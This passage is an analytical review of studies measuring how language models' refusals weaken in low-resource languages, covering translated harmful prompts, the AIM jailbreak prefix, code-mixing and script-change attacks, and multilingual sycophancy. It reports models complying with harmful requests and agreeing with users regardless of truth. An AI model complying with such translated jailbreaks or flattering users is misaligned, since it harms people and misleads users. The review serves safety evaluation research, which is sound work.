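Apart from Thai, the two studies' rates differ by less than two points, although they used different prompts, translators and judges. They also tested different low-resource languages: the first used Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong and Guarani, and the second used Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. Bengali had the highest GPT-4 rate of the second study's low-resource languages, but the first study classed it as mid-resource.

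### Requests with an added instruction

Deng and colleagues then put the English text of AIM before each translated prompt to imitate a user who deliberately seeks harmful content. The unsafe rate averaged 80.92% for ChatGPT and 40.71% for GPT-4 across the nine languages.

The rise in unsafe response rates from high- to low-resource languages disappeared under these conditions. ChatGPT's rate was slightly lower in the low tier than in the high tier. GPT-4's was highest in the low tier, but by less than 5 points, and lowest in the middle tier. Rates differed much more within a tier. GPT-4 gave unsafe replies to 30% of the Arabic prompts and 47% of the Thai ones, though both languages are mid-resource. Javanese had ChatGPT's lowest rate and GPT-4's highest. Only the gap between English and the other languages remained, at about 9 points for ChatGPT and 12 for GPT-4.

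ChatGPT's rates may have been too close to the maximum to differ much between tiers, but GPT-4's were not. Deng and colleagues suggest that the added instruction dominates the model's decision, so the language of the request hardly matters. The language may also have mattered little because AIM is much longer than most of the requests, so the model was reading mostly English in every tier.

A further test partly supports the second explanation. When the team translated AIM as well, ChatGPT's average unsafe rate fell from 80.92% to 58.66%, with the largest fall in the low-resource languages and the smallest in the high-resource ones. The tiers had started almost level, so the low-resource languages ended up with the lowest unsafe rate, the reverse of the order for plain requests. The team guesses that ChatGPT did not fully understand the instruction in those languages. The higher unsafe rate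 in low-resource languages was therefore found for plain requests, and it may not hold when an attacker adds something else to the request.

### Harmful replies and irrelevant ones

Besides the following rate (the share of relevant replies), Shen and colleagues reported a *harmful rate* for each language, which leaves out the irrelevant replies:

$$\text{harmful rate} = \frac{\text{harmful}}{\text{harmful} + \text{harmless}}$$

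In French, GPT-4 had a harmful rate of 0% and a following rate of 100%. In Kamba, a language of Kenya, the rates were 28% and 65%. The harmful rate counts only relevant replies, so out of 100 Kamba replies, 35 were irrelevant, about 47 were refusals and about 18 were harmful. Reading the 28% as a share of all replies would overstate the number of harmful ones by about half.

All nine high-resource languages had harmful rates between 0% and 2%. The low-resource rates ran from 25% in Halh Mongolian to 38% in Igbo, with nothing in between the two groups. The low-resource average is 30%, or about 22% if irrelevant replies stay in the total. (The paper's introduction gives 35% for the harmful rate and 80% for the following rate, but its own table averages 30% and 74%.)

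The gap between the two groups is much larger here than in MultiJail. The choice of languages can't be the whole reason, because the results also differ for Javanese, which both studies tested. Shen and colleagues found that about 27% of all GPT-4's Javanese replies were harmful, while Deng and colleagues found 11%. The studies used different prompts, and one translated them with a program while the other used native speakers. Shen and colleagues also had GPT-4 judge its own replies and lacked the budget for a careful human check.

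The disagreement is worse for Llama 2, whose 7-billion-parameter chat version both teams tested. Deng and colleagues found that the unsafe rate hardly changed, from 0.63% in English to an average of 1.7% in the low-resource languages, while Shen and colleagues found that the harmful rate rose from 30% to 57%. Leaving out irrelevant replies can't explain the difference between the English figures, because 89% of the English replies were relevant. Nothing in either paper shows which result is right.

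### XSafety sorted by web share

Wang and colleagues did not divide their languages into tiers, so this report groups them using the Common Crawl cut-offs. Chinese, French, Russian, German, Spanish and Japanese are high-resource, Arabic and Hindi are mid-resource, and Bengali is low-resource. The averages below are calculated from the published rates for each language.

| Model | English | High | Mid | Low (Bengali only) |
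|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 1.0% | 13.1% | 13.8% | 37.4% |
| PaLM-2 | 10.3% | 18.6% | 17.2% | 21.9% |
| Vicuna | 6.0% | 16.6% | 59.9% | 81.6% |
| Llama 2 | 14.6% | 21.5% | 36.5% (Hindi only) | – |

English was the safest language for every model. ChatGPT was slightly less safe in the middle tier than in the high tier, and Vicuna, an open model built on the first Llama, was far less safe there. PaLM-2, Google's model, was slightly safer in the middle tier. The least safe language was Bengali for ChatGPT and Vicuna, and Japanese for PaLM-2, which had an unsafe response rate of 29.9% in that language.

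Wang and colleagues observe that the least safe languages generally have the least pretraining data. This holds for Hindi and Bengali but not for the safer languages. OpenAI has not published ChatGPT's training mix, so the team used GPT-3's as a rough guide. ChatGPT's unsafe rates were higher in French (13.7%) and German (14.7%) than in Chinese (8.1%) and Arabic (9.2%), even though French and German made up 1.82% and 1.47% of GPT-3's data, and Chinese and Arabic only 0.10% and 0.03%.

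Even Hindi's position is uncertain. Two annotators labelled 250 ChatGPT replies in each of eight languages, from five of the 14 categories, and found 9.3% unsafe in Hindi, 9.5% in Spanish and 9.0% in German. The eight languages did not include Arabic or Bengali. A smaller test of Claude 3 and Gemini, with four categories, also found a gap between English and the other languages, but no clear order among the others. Claude 3's unsafe rate was 6.2% in English, 15.5% in Chinese, 17.1% in Bengali and 18.5% in Hindi.

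### The middle tier

The difference between high- and low-resource languages also appeared in at least one much later comparison. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, which covers three models, refusal of harmful requests fell from 87.9% in high-resource languages to 43.9% in low-resource ones. There is much less early evidence about mid-resource languages. Shen and colleagues had no middle tier, and the other early studies, apart from the 15-prompt pilot, tested two to four mid-resource languages each.

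For plain requests to GPT-4 and ChatGPT, the average unsafe response rate in mid-resource languages fell between the high-resource and low-resource averages in every study that defined three tiers, but its position between them depended on the model. GPT-4's mid-resource average was 15% of the way from the high-resource average to the low-resource one in the results of Yong and colleagues, and 8% of the way in those of Deng and colleagues. ChatGPT's was 66% of the way when Deng and colleagues tested it on the same prompts and languages as GPT-4.

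The open models don't follow this order, as both were least safe in the middle tier of the MultiJail test. Llama 2's unsafe rate was 2.2% in the high tier, 4.6% in the middle and 1.7% in the low tier, and Vicuna's was 40%, 43% and 29%. But both also gave many invalid replies in the low-resource languages (33% for Llama 2 and 62% for Vicuna). Among valid replies only, Vicuna's rates become 44%, 57% and 75%, which follow the expected order. Llama 2 remains least safe in the middle tier, mostly because of Arabic.

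These studies also disagree on which languages belong in the middle tier. Grouping the MultiJail results by the classes that Yong and colleagues used would make Arabic, Korean and Vietnamese all high-resource, move Bengali into the middle tier with Thai, and leave only Swahili and Javanese as low-resource.

| MultiJail, plain requests | High | Mid | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, by Common Crawl share | 4.3% | 11.3% | 14.9% |
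| ChatGPT, by the classes of Joshi and colleagues | 5.8% | 23.2% | 8.3% |
| GPT-4, by Common Crawl share | 3.6% | 4.1% | 10.2% |
| GPT-4, by the classes of Joshi and colleagues | 3.6% | 8.9% | 8.9% |

Under the second grouping, ChatGPT's unsafe rate is nearly three times as high in mid-resource languages as in low-resource ones, and GPT-4's is the same in both. Most of the change from the first grouping comes from Bengali, which has the highest unsafe rate of the nine languages for both models.

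## Does refusal weaken gradually or drop suddenly as resources shrink?

The early studies tested too few mid-resource languages to show the shape of the decline. Two studies from 2026 tested more languages on open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In both, refusal rates fall much more between the middle and bottom of the resource scale than between the top and middle. This pattern suggests a sudden drop, but a steady decline could also produce it if the resource tiers are unevenly spaced, or if the same underlying change shifts a percentage more near 50% than near 0% or 100%.

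### Refusal rates in 23 languages

*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* tests Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, Google's Gemma-2-9B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B in ten high-, seven mid- and six low-resource languages, sorted by Common Crawl share. Each model received 572 harmful requests in each language, along with 500 harmless ones from Alpaca, a general instruction set, which help show whether a model refuses because of the harm or for some other reason. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each reply was a refusal.

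| Share refused | High | Mid | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, Qwen | 85.6% | 74.4% | 28.8% |
| Harmful requests, Gemma | 94.5% | 92.5% | 70.3% |
| Harmful requests, Llama | 83.5% | 69.8% | 32.5% |
| Harmful requests, average | 87.9% | 78.9% | 43.9% |
| Harmless requests, average | 1.1% | 1.7% | 9.8% |

The average refusal rate for harmful requests falls by 9 points from high- to mid-resource languages and by 35 points from mid- to low-resource ones. All three models show this pattern.

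Refusal rates for individual languages separate low-resource from mid-resource languages more clearly than mid-resource from high-resource ones. In every model, each low-resource language has a lower refusal rate than every mid-resource language, but the high and middle tiers overlap. Qwen refused more harmful requests in Arabic (82.5%), a mid-resource language, than in Chinese (81.3%) or Japanese (80.8%), which are high-resource. Llama refused only 57.0% in Japanese, less than in any mid-resource language except Korean (50.5%).

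However, only Qwen's results look like a sudden drop between tiers. Its lowest mid-resource rate is 66.3%, in Hindi, and its highest low-resource rate is 43.5%, in Yoruba. For Gemma, the corresponding rates are much closer, at 88.3% in Korean and 86.2% in Swahili. Llama's rates fall from 92.7% in English to 38.6% in Swahili with no gap of more than 10 points. Its widest gap comes below Swahili, within the low-resource tier, where the rate is 20.8% in Yoruba and 9.8% in Amharic.

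The order of the low-resource languages by refusal rate also changes from model to model. Within this tier, Gemma refuses most often in Swahili, where Qwen has its second-lowest rate (22.9%). Qwen refuses most often in Yoruba, where Llama has its second-lowest rate. Web share can't explain these reversals because it is the same for every model. Qwen's high rate in Yoruba is misleading, because it also refused 39.8% of the harmless requests in that language. Without Yoruba, the low tier's average refusal rate falls from about 10% to 6.5% for harmless requests but stays at 43.9% for harmful ones.

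### The same rates as normal scores

Percentages can make an even decline look uneven. Suppose a model gives each request a harmfulness score and refuses if the score is above a fixed threshold. If the scores of harmful requests follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), the refusal rate is

$$r = \Phi(z)$$

where $z$ is the distance of the average score above the threshold, in standard deviations, and $\Phi$ is the share of a normal distribution that lies below $z$. Lowering $z$ from 2 to 1.5 reduces refusal from 97.7% to 93.3%, a fall of about 4 points. Lowering it from 0.25 to −0.25 reduces refusal from 59.9% to 40.1%, a fall of about 20 points. The model's scores shift by the same amount in both cases, but the second looks far more dramatic because it happens near 50%.

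Inverting the formula converts each refusal rate to a normal score. The figures below are calculated from the published averages and do not appear in the paper.

| | High | Mid | Low | Fall from high to mid | Fall from mid to low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 1.06 | 0.66 | −0.56 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Gemma | 1.60 | 1.44 | 0.53 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Llama | 0.97 | 0.52 | −0.45 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| All three | 1.17 | 0.80 | −0.15 | 0.4 | 1.0 |

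For every model, the larger fall is still between mid- and low-resource languages. But it is now about two and a half times the fall from high- to mid-resource languages, compared with nearly four times in percentage points, so the percentage scale exaggerated the difference between the two falls.

The uneven spacing of the tiers probably accounts for some of the rest. My rough guess is that a typical language's share of the crawl is 3% in the high tier, 0.3% in the middle tier and 0.005% in the low tier, where the figure is close to the share that Keenable's report gives for Amharic. The share falls tenfold from high to mid and sixtyfold from mid to low. If the normal score fell by the same amount with every tenfold drop in share, its fall from mid to low would be about 1.8 times its fall from high to mid. The measured ratio is higher, so refusal may well weaken faster at low resource levels,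 but these typical shares are too uncertain to prove it.

The threshold model also assumes that every reply reflects a judgment about harm. The judge was instructed to count garbled, irrelevant or wrong-language replies as non-refusals unless they clearly declined the request. Some of the drop in the low tier's refusal rate therefore comes from replies in which the language model didn't understand the question.

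### Minionese and its "sharp" change

Ifebi and colleagues report a sharp change in safety between Tier 2 (Arabic, Russian, Korean and Japanese) and Tier 3 (Turkish, Indonesian, Hindi and Swahili) of their four tiers. They found this change in all three models they tested, and suggest that refusal drops at a threshold rather than declining continuously.

The team used 385 harmful prompts from AdvBench and tested the same versions of Llama and Qwen as the 23-language study, along with Aya-Expanse-8B, a model built for multilingual use. They counted an attack as successful if the judge model WildGuard did not classify the reply as a refusal. They tested plain translations of the prompts and three kinds of alteration: mixing English with the other language, changing the script, and translating back and forth several times.

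Attacks using plain translation succeeded against Llama an average of about 8% of the time in Tier 1, which includes English, Chinese and German, and more than 70% of the time in Tiers 3 and 4. In Tier 4, the average was nearly 80% for Llama, about 55% for Qwen and 35% for Aya. Llama's Tier 4 rates were 100% in Yoruba, 98% in Scottish Gaelic and 97% in Zulu, so the other two languages, Guaraní and Javanese, must have averaged only about 50%.

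The evidence for a sharp change is a separate set of percentages, which describe how much of each tier shows refusing behaviour.

| Refusing behaviour | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 80% | 75% | 31% |
| Qwen | 80% | 88% | 50% |
| Aya | 75% | 75% | 31% |

The table's percentages seem to show how many combinations of language and prompt type the team classed as refusing, with plain translation and the three alterations pooled together. They are probably not shares of replies. Four languages with four kinds of prompt make 16 combinations, and the figures for Tiers 2 and 3 all match a whole number out of 16. For example, 14 of 16 is 88% and 5 of 16 is 31%. Tier 1 has five languages and 20 combinations, and its figures match whole numbers out of 20.

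Classifying each combination as either refusing or not can make a gradual decline look sudden. If a combination counts as refusing when the model declines more than half of its requests, a fall from 55% to 45% changes its classification, just as a fall from 95% to 5% would. If several languages crossed that threshold at about the same resource level, refusal would appear to collapse.

Counting combinations also helps explain an apparent contradiction in Aya's results. Its average success rate in Tier 4 was about 35% with plain translation, yet the paper reports that Aya complied in 95% of the tier. The first figure is a share of replies and the second is probably 19 of 20 combinations, so they could differ widely. But the paper also reports a 0% success rate for Aya in two Tier 4 combinations, Yoruba and Scottish Gaelic in altered script, which leaves at most 18 in which it could have complied.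 At least one of the published figures must be wrong or mean something else.

The rates for individual languages weaken the claim more. With plain translation, Llama's success rate in Hindi was 15%, much closer to its Tier 1 average than to the rates of 70% or more in the lower tiers. Hindi is in Tier 3, as is Swahili, the outlier in which Qwen failed to refuse 96% of requests. The boundary between Tiers 2 and 3 therefore does not separate safe languages from unsafe ones. Ifebi and colleagues themselves call resource tier an imperfect proxy for safety risk.

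Both 2026 studies used Google Translate and counted every non-refusal, and they shared two models, so some of their results can be compared directly.

| Harmful requests not refused | *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* | Ifebi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, Hindi | 33% | 15% |
| Llama, Yoruba | 79% | 100% |
| Qwen, Swahili | 77% | 96% |
| Qwen, Yoruba | 57% | 75% |

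Both studies put the languages in the same order, but the gap between Hindi and Yoruba for Llama is 46 points in one and 85 in the other. The prompts only partly overlapped, and WildGuard judged English translations of the replies while GPT-4o-mini judged the originals. Either difference could make the decline look steeper, and nobody has tested which one did.

### Harmful replies in ten languages

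Both of those studies measured the drop in refusals, not the rise in harmful replies. In *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?*, Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter (2025) counted only replies that GPT-4o labelled unsafe. They tested six models in ten languages on 200 prompts from HarmBench and all 520 from AdvBench. The published rates correspond to whole numbers of replies out of 200 or 520, so they evidently kept invalid replies in the total but didn't count them as unsafe.

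For Qwen2.5-7B in Swahili, the result depends heavily on the measure. Ifebi and colleagues counted 96% of its replies to AdvBench prompts as successes, while Atil and colleagues counted only 36% as unsafe. The first team used 385 prompts and the second 520, but that difference can hardly explain a gap of 60 points. Apparently, either most of the replies that were not refusals were also not harmful, or GPT-4o misclassified harmful replies as safe.

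Atil and colleagues classify German, Chinese, Spanish and English as high-resource, Turkish, Arabic and Korean as mid-resource, and Bengali, Telugu and Swahili as low-resource. The table gives tier averages for the two smallest models on plain requests, calculated from the rates for individual languages. The last two columns give the rise between tiers, measured in normal scores.

| Unsafe replies | High | Mid | Low | Rise from high to mid | Rise from mid to low |
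|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, AdvBench | 0.7% | 3.7% | 38.3% | 0.65 | 1.50 |
| Qwen 7B, HarmBench | 14.1% | 20.7% | 36.3% | 0.26 | 0.47 |
| Llama 8B, AdvBench | 3.3% | 17.2% | 40.3% | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Llama 8B, HarmBench | 10.8% | 36.0% | 49.7% | 0.88 | 0.35 |

Qwen again changes most between mid- and low-resource languages, on both prompt sets. Llama changes most between high- and mid-resource languages, the opposite of its pattern in the 23-language study. This difference is probably due partly to which mid-resource languages were tested. On HarmBench, Llama's unsafe rate was 46.5% in Turkish and 42.5% in Korean, but only 19.0% in Arabic. Korean was also Llama's weakest mid-resource language in the 23-language study, but that study had seven mid-resource languages, and Turkish was not one of them. With only three languages in the tier, one or two weak ones can determine whether the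 largest change comes before or after it.

Atil and colleagues also compared unsafe rates on HarmBench with accuracy on translated exam questions, and found that unsafe rates tended to be lower where accuracy was higher (Spearman correlation −0.70). The correlation would be −1 if higher accuracy always came with a lower unsafe rate, and 0 if the two rankings were unrelated. The accuracy figures cover eight of the ten languages, because the exam had no Turkish or Telugu version.

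The correlation seems to pool all six models, which could inflate it, since the more accurate models might also be safer for reasons unrelated to language. Ranking the eight languages within each model avoids this. This calculation, which is not in the paper, gives correlations of −0.97 for Llama 8B, −0.72 for Qwen 7B, and between −0.74 and −0.98 for three of the other four models. Claude Sonnet 4 is the exception at +0.31, but its unsafe rate never exceeded 6% in any language, so its ranking depends on a handful of replies.

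Accuracy and safety are therefore quite strongly correlated in this sample. The rank correlation can't show whether safety declines gradually or suddenly, because it would be the same in either case. If safety follows competence this closely, a model that becomes less safe in Bengali may simply be getting worse at Bengali in general.

### Is the loss specific to safety?

In *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026) studied sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user whether or not the user is right, on both harmless and dangerous topics. They wrote prompts in which a user states an opinion and asks for agreement, with 150 prompts for each of 33 topics in each of 38 languages. Seventeen topics were neutral, such as diet and technology, twelve were controversial, and four were safety-critical, such as illegal activities and drug use.

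The six models did not write replies. For each prompt, the team prepared one reply that agreed with the user and one that disagreed or refused, and calculated which of the two the model found more probable. The score of a reply was

$$\text{score} = \frac{\log p_1 + \log p_2 + \cdots + \log p_n}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens in the reply and $p_k$ is the probability that the model gives to the $k$th token once it has read the prompt and the tokens before it. Dividing by $n$ keeps long replies from losing merely because they are long. The sycophancy rate is the share of prompts for which the agreeing reply had the higher score.

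Shah and colleagues classed 19 languages as high-resource, 14 as low-resource and five as "zero-shot". The zero-shot languages (Khmer, Lao, Burmese, Assamese and Odia) are almost absent from the data used to train models to follow instructions. The low-resource tier includes Hindi and Persian, which are mid-resource under the Common Crawl cut-offs.

| Sycophancy rate | High-resource | Low-resource | Zero-shot |
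|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.1% | 31.5% | 35.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 42.5% | 45.2% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 37.3% | 46.6% | 55.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0% | 52.8% | 57.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.0% | 26.9% | 39.2% |
| Sarvam-M | 20.5% | 19.5% | 56.8% |

Every model was most sycophantic in the zero-shot languages, but the pattern of increase varied. In Qwen and Mistral, sycophancy rose mostly between the high- and low-resource tiers and then levelled off. In Gemma 3 and Sarvam-M, a 24-billion-parameter model specialised in Indian languages, it was nearly flat across those two tiers and then rose abruptly. Shah and colleagues attribute this to the languages that the developers of these two models covered. Eleven of the 14 low-resource languages are South Asian, which fits that explanation for Sarvam-M, although Assamese and Odia are Indian languages too. If coverage is the cause, where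 the rise occurs depends on the model and its training, so no single threshold of web share will fit every model.

The team also found that general-purpose models were more sycophantic in languages where they split the average word into more tokens. This is a correlation, though the team calls it causal evidence. Languages with little training text tend to have both more tokens per word and less safety data, so the lack of safety data could explain the result.

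The gap between high-resource and zero-shot languages was almost the same size on every kind of topic. Averaged over the six models, it was about 22 points on safety-critical topics and 20 on neutral ones. The exceptions were Aya, whose gap was slightly smaller on safety-critical topics (14 points, against 18 on neutral ones), and Sarvam-M, whose gap was slightly larger (41 against 35).

Shah and colleagues conclude that safety training gives no extra protection on dangerous topics in these languages. But the result could equally reflect a more general loss of ability, such as poor reading. If safety training alone had failed to carry over, the gap should be wider on dangerous topics than on diet or technology, whereas a model that could barely read Khmer would do worse on all of them. Given two replies, such a model would also pick the agreeing one about half the time by chance, and four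 of the six zero-shot rates are within 8 points of 50%. The method removes the effect of clumsy writing, as intended, but not that of poor reading. Chance alone doesn't explain all the results, because several models passed 70% on safety-critical topics in languages such as Khmer and Lao.

*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* calls the failure selective, because the models stopped refusing many harmful requests in low-resource languages while still answering most harmless ones. This pattern suggests a loss specific to safety, but the judge checked only whether a reply was a refusal, so a model that produced nonsense would also appear to be answering harmless requests. Qwen may have done this in Amharic, where it refused 4.4% of harmful requests and 5.4% of harmless ones and so showed no sign of telling them apart.

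Gemma's results in Swahili separate safety from general ability much more clearly. It refused 86.2% of harmful requests and only 1.0% of harmless ones, but scored 28.9% on Global-MMLU, an exam with four options per question, where guessing would score about 25%. The exam score may understate what Gemma knows, since some models lose marks over the format of their answers. If the score is accurate, a model can keep refusing harmful requests in a language where it fails at harder tasks. Conversely, in most low-resource languages the models' internal activations still separated harmful from harmless requests, even where the models had largely stopped refusing. Poor comprehension therefore probably doesn't fully explain the drop in refusals, at least for these three models.

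## Does the pattern hold in recent large models?

Companies have since replaced the commercial models that the early studies tested, and most of the 2026 results so far come from open models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Newer and larger models behave less uniformly. Most of them still refuse less often in low-resource languages than in English. Whether they also produce harmful replies more often in those languages depends on the model and the prompts, and a few produce them more often in English.

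### The English reversal

Zhang and colleagues sent the MultiJail prompts to 16 models from five commercial families (GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek). They ran most of the models at four levels of randomness in word choice, for 61 configurations in all. Each configuration answered each of the 3,150 prompts ten times, which produced about 1.9 million replies. GPT-5.2 scored every reply from 1 (full compliance) to 5 (clear refusal), and the team counted scores of 4 and 5 as safe.

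These models are recent, but most are not the largest. Nearly all are their companies' cheaper, faster versions, such as GPT-4.1-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5.

In 22 of the 61 configurations, English had the highest unsafe response rate of all ten languages. If language made no difference, this would happen by chance in about six. The 22 were all 16 Grok configurations, all four DeepSeek configurations and two of the five Claude configurations. GPT models followed the older pattern more closely and were often least safe in Swahili or Javanese.

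Counting configurations makes the reversal look more widespread than it is. Changing the randomness setting hardly changes a model's behaviour, so the 16 Grok configurations amount to four models from one company, which probably share much of their training. With one configuration per model, English was the least safe language for six of the 16 models. Grok was also the least safe family, with unsafe response rates of 5.3% to 28.1%, while no Claude, GPT or DeepSeek configuration exceeded 6.6%. Grok's high rates are why English has the highest rate when Zhang and colleagues pool all the models.

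Grok might have seemed safer in low-resource languages only because it misunderstood the requests. To check this, the team used GPT-4.1-mini to look for replies in which Grok had not understood the language.

| Grok, all 16 configurations | Unsafe | Failed to understand | Unsafe, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 22.0% | 0.6% | 22.3% |
| Javanese | 15.4% | 4.0% | 16.1% |
| Swahili | 14.7% | 1.8% | 15.0% |
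| Bengali | 12.3% | 0.7% | 12.5% |

Zhang and colleagues report an overall misunderstanding rate of 2.2%, which matches the rate for the three low-resource languages combined. Removing those replies barely changes the gap. The check would catch replies in which Grok asked for a translation or went off topic, but it would probably miss subtler errors because its instructions classed any reply that engaged with the content as genuine. The team also read 300 prompt-reply pairs from the configurations that were least safe in English, and found detailed compliance in English and short refusals in the low-resource language.

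Most of the reversal comes from the Grok versions that answer without first writing out their reasoning. Their unsafe rate was 35.4% in English and 18.8% in Bengali. In the reasoning versions, the rates were 10.0% and 6.8%.

The team repeated the test on about 3,000 prompts from XSafety, with one reply to each prompt, and excluded eight Gemini configurations that had returned errors. English was again the least safe language in 22 configurations, out of 53, but eight GPT configurations had joined the group and eight Grok configurations had left it. Zhang and colleagues reasonably take this as evidence that the reversal isn't specific to Grok on one prompt set. However, half of the Grok configurations no longer showed the reversal when the prompts changed, so a model doesn't have a fixed order of languages from safest to least safe.

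### Separating the model from the language

The item-response model that Zhang and colleagues fitted to their data separates the effects of the model, the language and the prompt. Written in terms of the odds of a safe reply, it is a simple sum:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{safe})}{P(\text{unsafe})} = \alpha_i\,\big[\theta_j + \delta_{jL} - \beta_i - \gamma_L - \tau_{iL}\big]$$

The model's general safety ($\theta_j$) and its strength in the language ($\delta_{jL}$) raise the odds of a safe response. The difficulty of the prompt ($\beta_i$), of the language ($\gamma_L$) and of that prompt in that language ($\tau_{iL}$) lowers them, and $\alpha_i$ scales the total.

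The formula helps explain why Grok's reversal looks so large. The average $\theta$ was 0.92 across all configurations and −0.36 for the Grok versions that don't reason first. For an English prompt with $\beta = 0$ and the average $\alpha$ of 2.72, the average configuration would reply safely 92% of the time and Grok 27% of the time. Suppose $\theta$ were 0.2 higher for both in Bengali, a figure invented for illustration. The average configuration would rise about 3 points to 95%, and Grok would rise 12 points to 39%. A small advantage in $\theta$ again produces a larger change in percentage when a model is close to 50%. Zhang and colleagues describe these Grok versions as only marginally safer outside English on the $\theta$ scale.

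The estimates depend on assumptions because the data determine only the total inside the brackets. If $\gamma$ for Swahili and every model's $\delta$ in Swahili both rose by 0.5, the predictions would not change. Changes in $\gamma$ and $\tau$ can offset each other in a similar way. To separate these terms, the team chose 40 prompts that seemed to behave alike in every language, held their $\tau$ close to zero, and assumed that most other prompts also had a $\tau$ near zero. Comparisons between models in the same language are therefore more reliable than any claim that a language is difficult in itself. In those comparisons, Claude and GPT are weaker outside English, and Grok and DeepSeek are stronger.

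Language is a poor predictor of whether a reply is safe. The study measured predictions by AUC, the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen safe reply above a randomly chosen unsafe one. Random guessing scores 0.5.

| What the prediction uses | AUC |
|---|---|
| The language's average rate | 0.53 |
| The model's average rate | 0.70 |
| The model's rate in that language | 0.71 |
| The prompt's rate in that language | 0.89 |
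| The full item-response model | 0.94 |

Opposite patterns in different families cancel out in the first row. They can't cancel in the third, where adding the language to the model improves the prediction by only 0.01. In this data, the choice of prompt matters far more than the choice among the ten languages.

Individual prompts still show some differences by resource level. Among prompts outside the 40 chosen ones, 44% in Javanese and 34% in Swahili had a positive $\tau$ larger than the language's general effect, compared with 17% to 27% in each of the other seven languages, including Bengali. Translation quality accounts for only about 1% of the variation in $\tau$. Models were also more likely in the low-resource languages to refuse a prompt on some of the ten tries and answer it on others, so a single reply is a less reliable measure there than in English.

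### Seven African languages

The ten MultiJail languages don't reach very far down the resource scale. TukaBench goes further down. All seven of its African languages would count as low-resource by web share, but Akinode and colleagues rank Swahili as the best resourced, followed by Hausa and Amharic, then isiXhosa, and finally Igbo, Chichewa and Yoruba.

The benchmark has three sets of harmful prompts for direct use. The first contains 100 prompts translated from JailbreakBench, an English collection, with their Western setting unchanged. The second adapts the same 100 prompts to African settings. The third contains 343 new prompts that people in Nigeria wrote in English. A translation program drafted each translation, and native speakers corrected it. GPT-4.1 then labelled the replies, but in a check its labels matched those of native speakers only 65% of the time.

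| Average of 16 models | English | Six African languages |
|---|---|---|
| Fulfilled | 15.8% | 17.2% |
| Refused | 78.1% | 62.7% |
| Deflected | 6.1% | 20.1% |

The six languages exclude isiXhosa, for which some Grok results are missing. (Averaging the 16 published rates gives slightly different African figures: 16.7% fulfilled, 63.5% refused and 19.8% deflected.)

From English to the African languages, refusals fell by 15.4 points, while deflections rose by 14.0 and fulfilled requests by only 1.4. A study that reported only fulfilled requests (the top row) would therefore find almost no difference between the languages. On the prompts from Nigeria, GPT-5.2's refusals fell even further, from 83.1% in English to 56.9% in Amharic, while the share it fulfilled rose only from 9.3% to 11.9%.

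The small rise in fulfilled requests is also an average of large changes in both directions. Ten models fulfilled more requests in the African languages and six fulfilled fewer. Refusal rates changed more consistently, falling in 14 of the 16 models. The exceptions were Grok-4, which refused 72.1% of requests in English and 78.7% in the African languages, and Google's open model Gemma-3-27B, which refused 64.8% and 75.5%.

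Grok-4 supports the reversal that Zhang and colleagues found. It fulfilled 23.1% of the requests in English and 9.0% in the African languages. Deflections can't fully explain this drop, since Grok-4 also refused more often in the African languages. Its successor, Grok-4.3, fulfilled 17.9% in English and 11.6% in the African languages. DeepSeek's reversal does not recur in DeepSeek-3.2, which fulfilled 11.4% in English and 18.5% in the African languages, where its refusal rate was 22 percentage points lower.

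### The same models on different prompts

The size of the gap depends heavily on which prompts the average includes. The averages below come from the rates by language that Akinode and colleagues published for nine of the models: GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Grok-3, Grok-4.3, three Claude models, Llama-4-Maverick and DeepSeek-3.2.

| | Translated prompts, fulfilled | Translated prompts, refused | Prompts from Nigeria, fulfilled | Prompts from Nigeria, refused |
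|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 5.8% | 92.4% | 22.5% | 69.8% |
| Swahili | 8.6% | 86.8% | 21.3% | 65.6% |
| Hausa | 13.9% | 77.6% | 20.4% | 62.6% |
| Amharic | 11.0% | 81.8% | 15.8% | 46.7% |
| Igbo | 17.8% | 73.6% | 21.3% | 55.8% |
| Chichewa | 18.0% | 68.3% | 19.9% | 57.3% |
| Yoruba | 22.4% | 61.6% | 21.2% | 54.3% |

The pattern from 2023 still holds on the translated prompts. The models fulfilled nearly four times as many requests in Yoruba as in English, and the three lowest-ranked languages had the three highest fulfillment rates. On the prompts from Nigeria, the fulfillment rate was almost the same in every language except Amharic, where it was lower. On both sets, the models refused less often in every other language than in English.

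A filter used to build the Nigerian set may partly explain the flat rates. While collecting prompts, the team discarded those that GPT-5.2 trivially refused. The prompts were written in English, so the filter favoured ones that already had some chance of drawing an unsafe response in English. That would raise the English rate and leave less room for a rise in other languages. The translated set had no such filter, and its prompts are more like those in MultiJail and AdvBench, so it gives a better comparison with the earlier studies.

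Adapting the translated prompts to African settings raised the share that these nine models fulfilled in the African languages from 15.3% to 20.5% on average. The increase was larger in English, from 5.8% to 17.0%. Akinode and colleagues conclude that African settings make models more vulnerable. However, the adapted prompts contain more names and details than the originals and are not strictly equivalent to them, so much of the effect probably comes from the wording of the requests rather than the language.

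### Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.2

Averages over nine models also hide how much the models differ. The table shows the share of translated prompts that each of three models fulfilled, followed by the share it refused. Each language had 100 prompts, so a difference of two or three percentage points means little.

| Fulfilled / refused | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.2 |
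|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2% / 98% | 2% / 94% | 1% / 99% |
| Swahili | 11% / 83% | 1% / 92% | 0% / 100% |
| Hausa | 34% / 45% | 3% / 92% | 4% / 93% |
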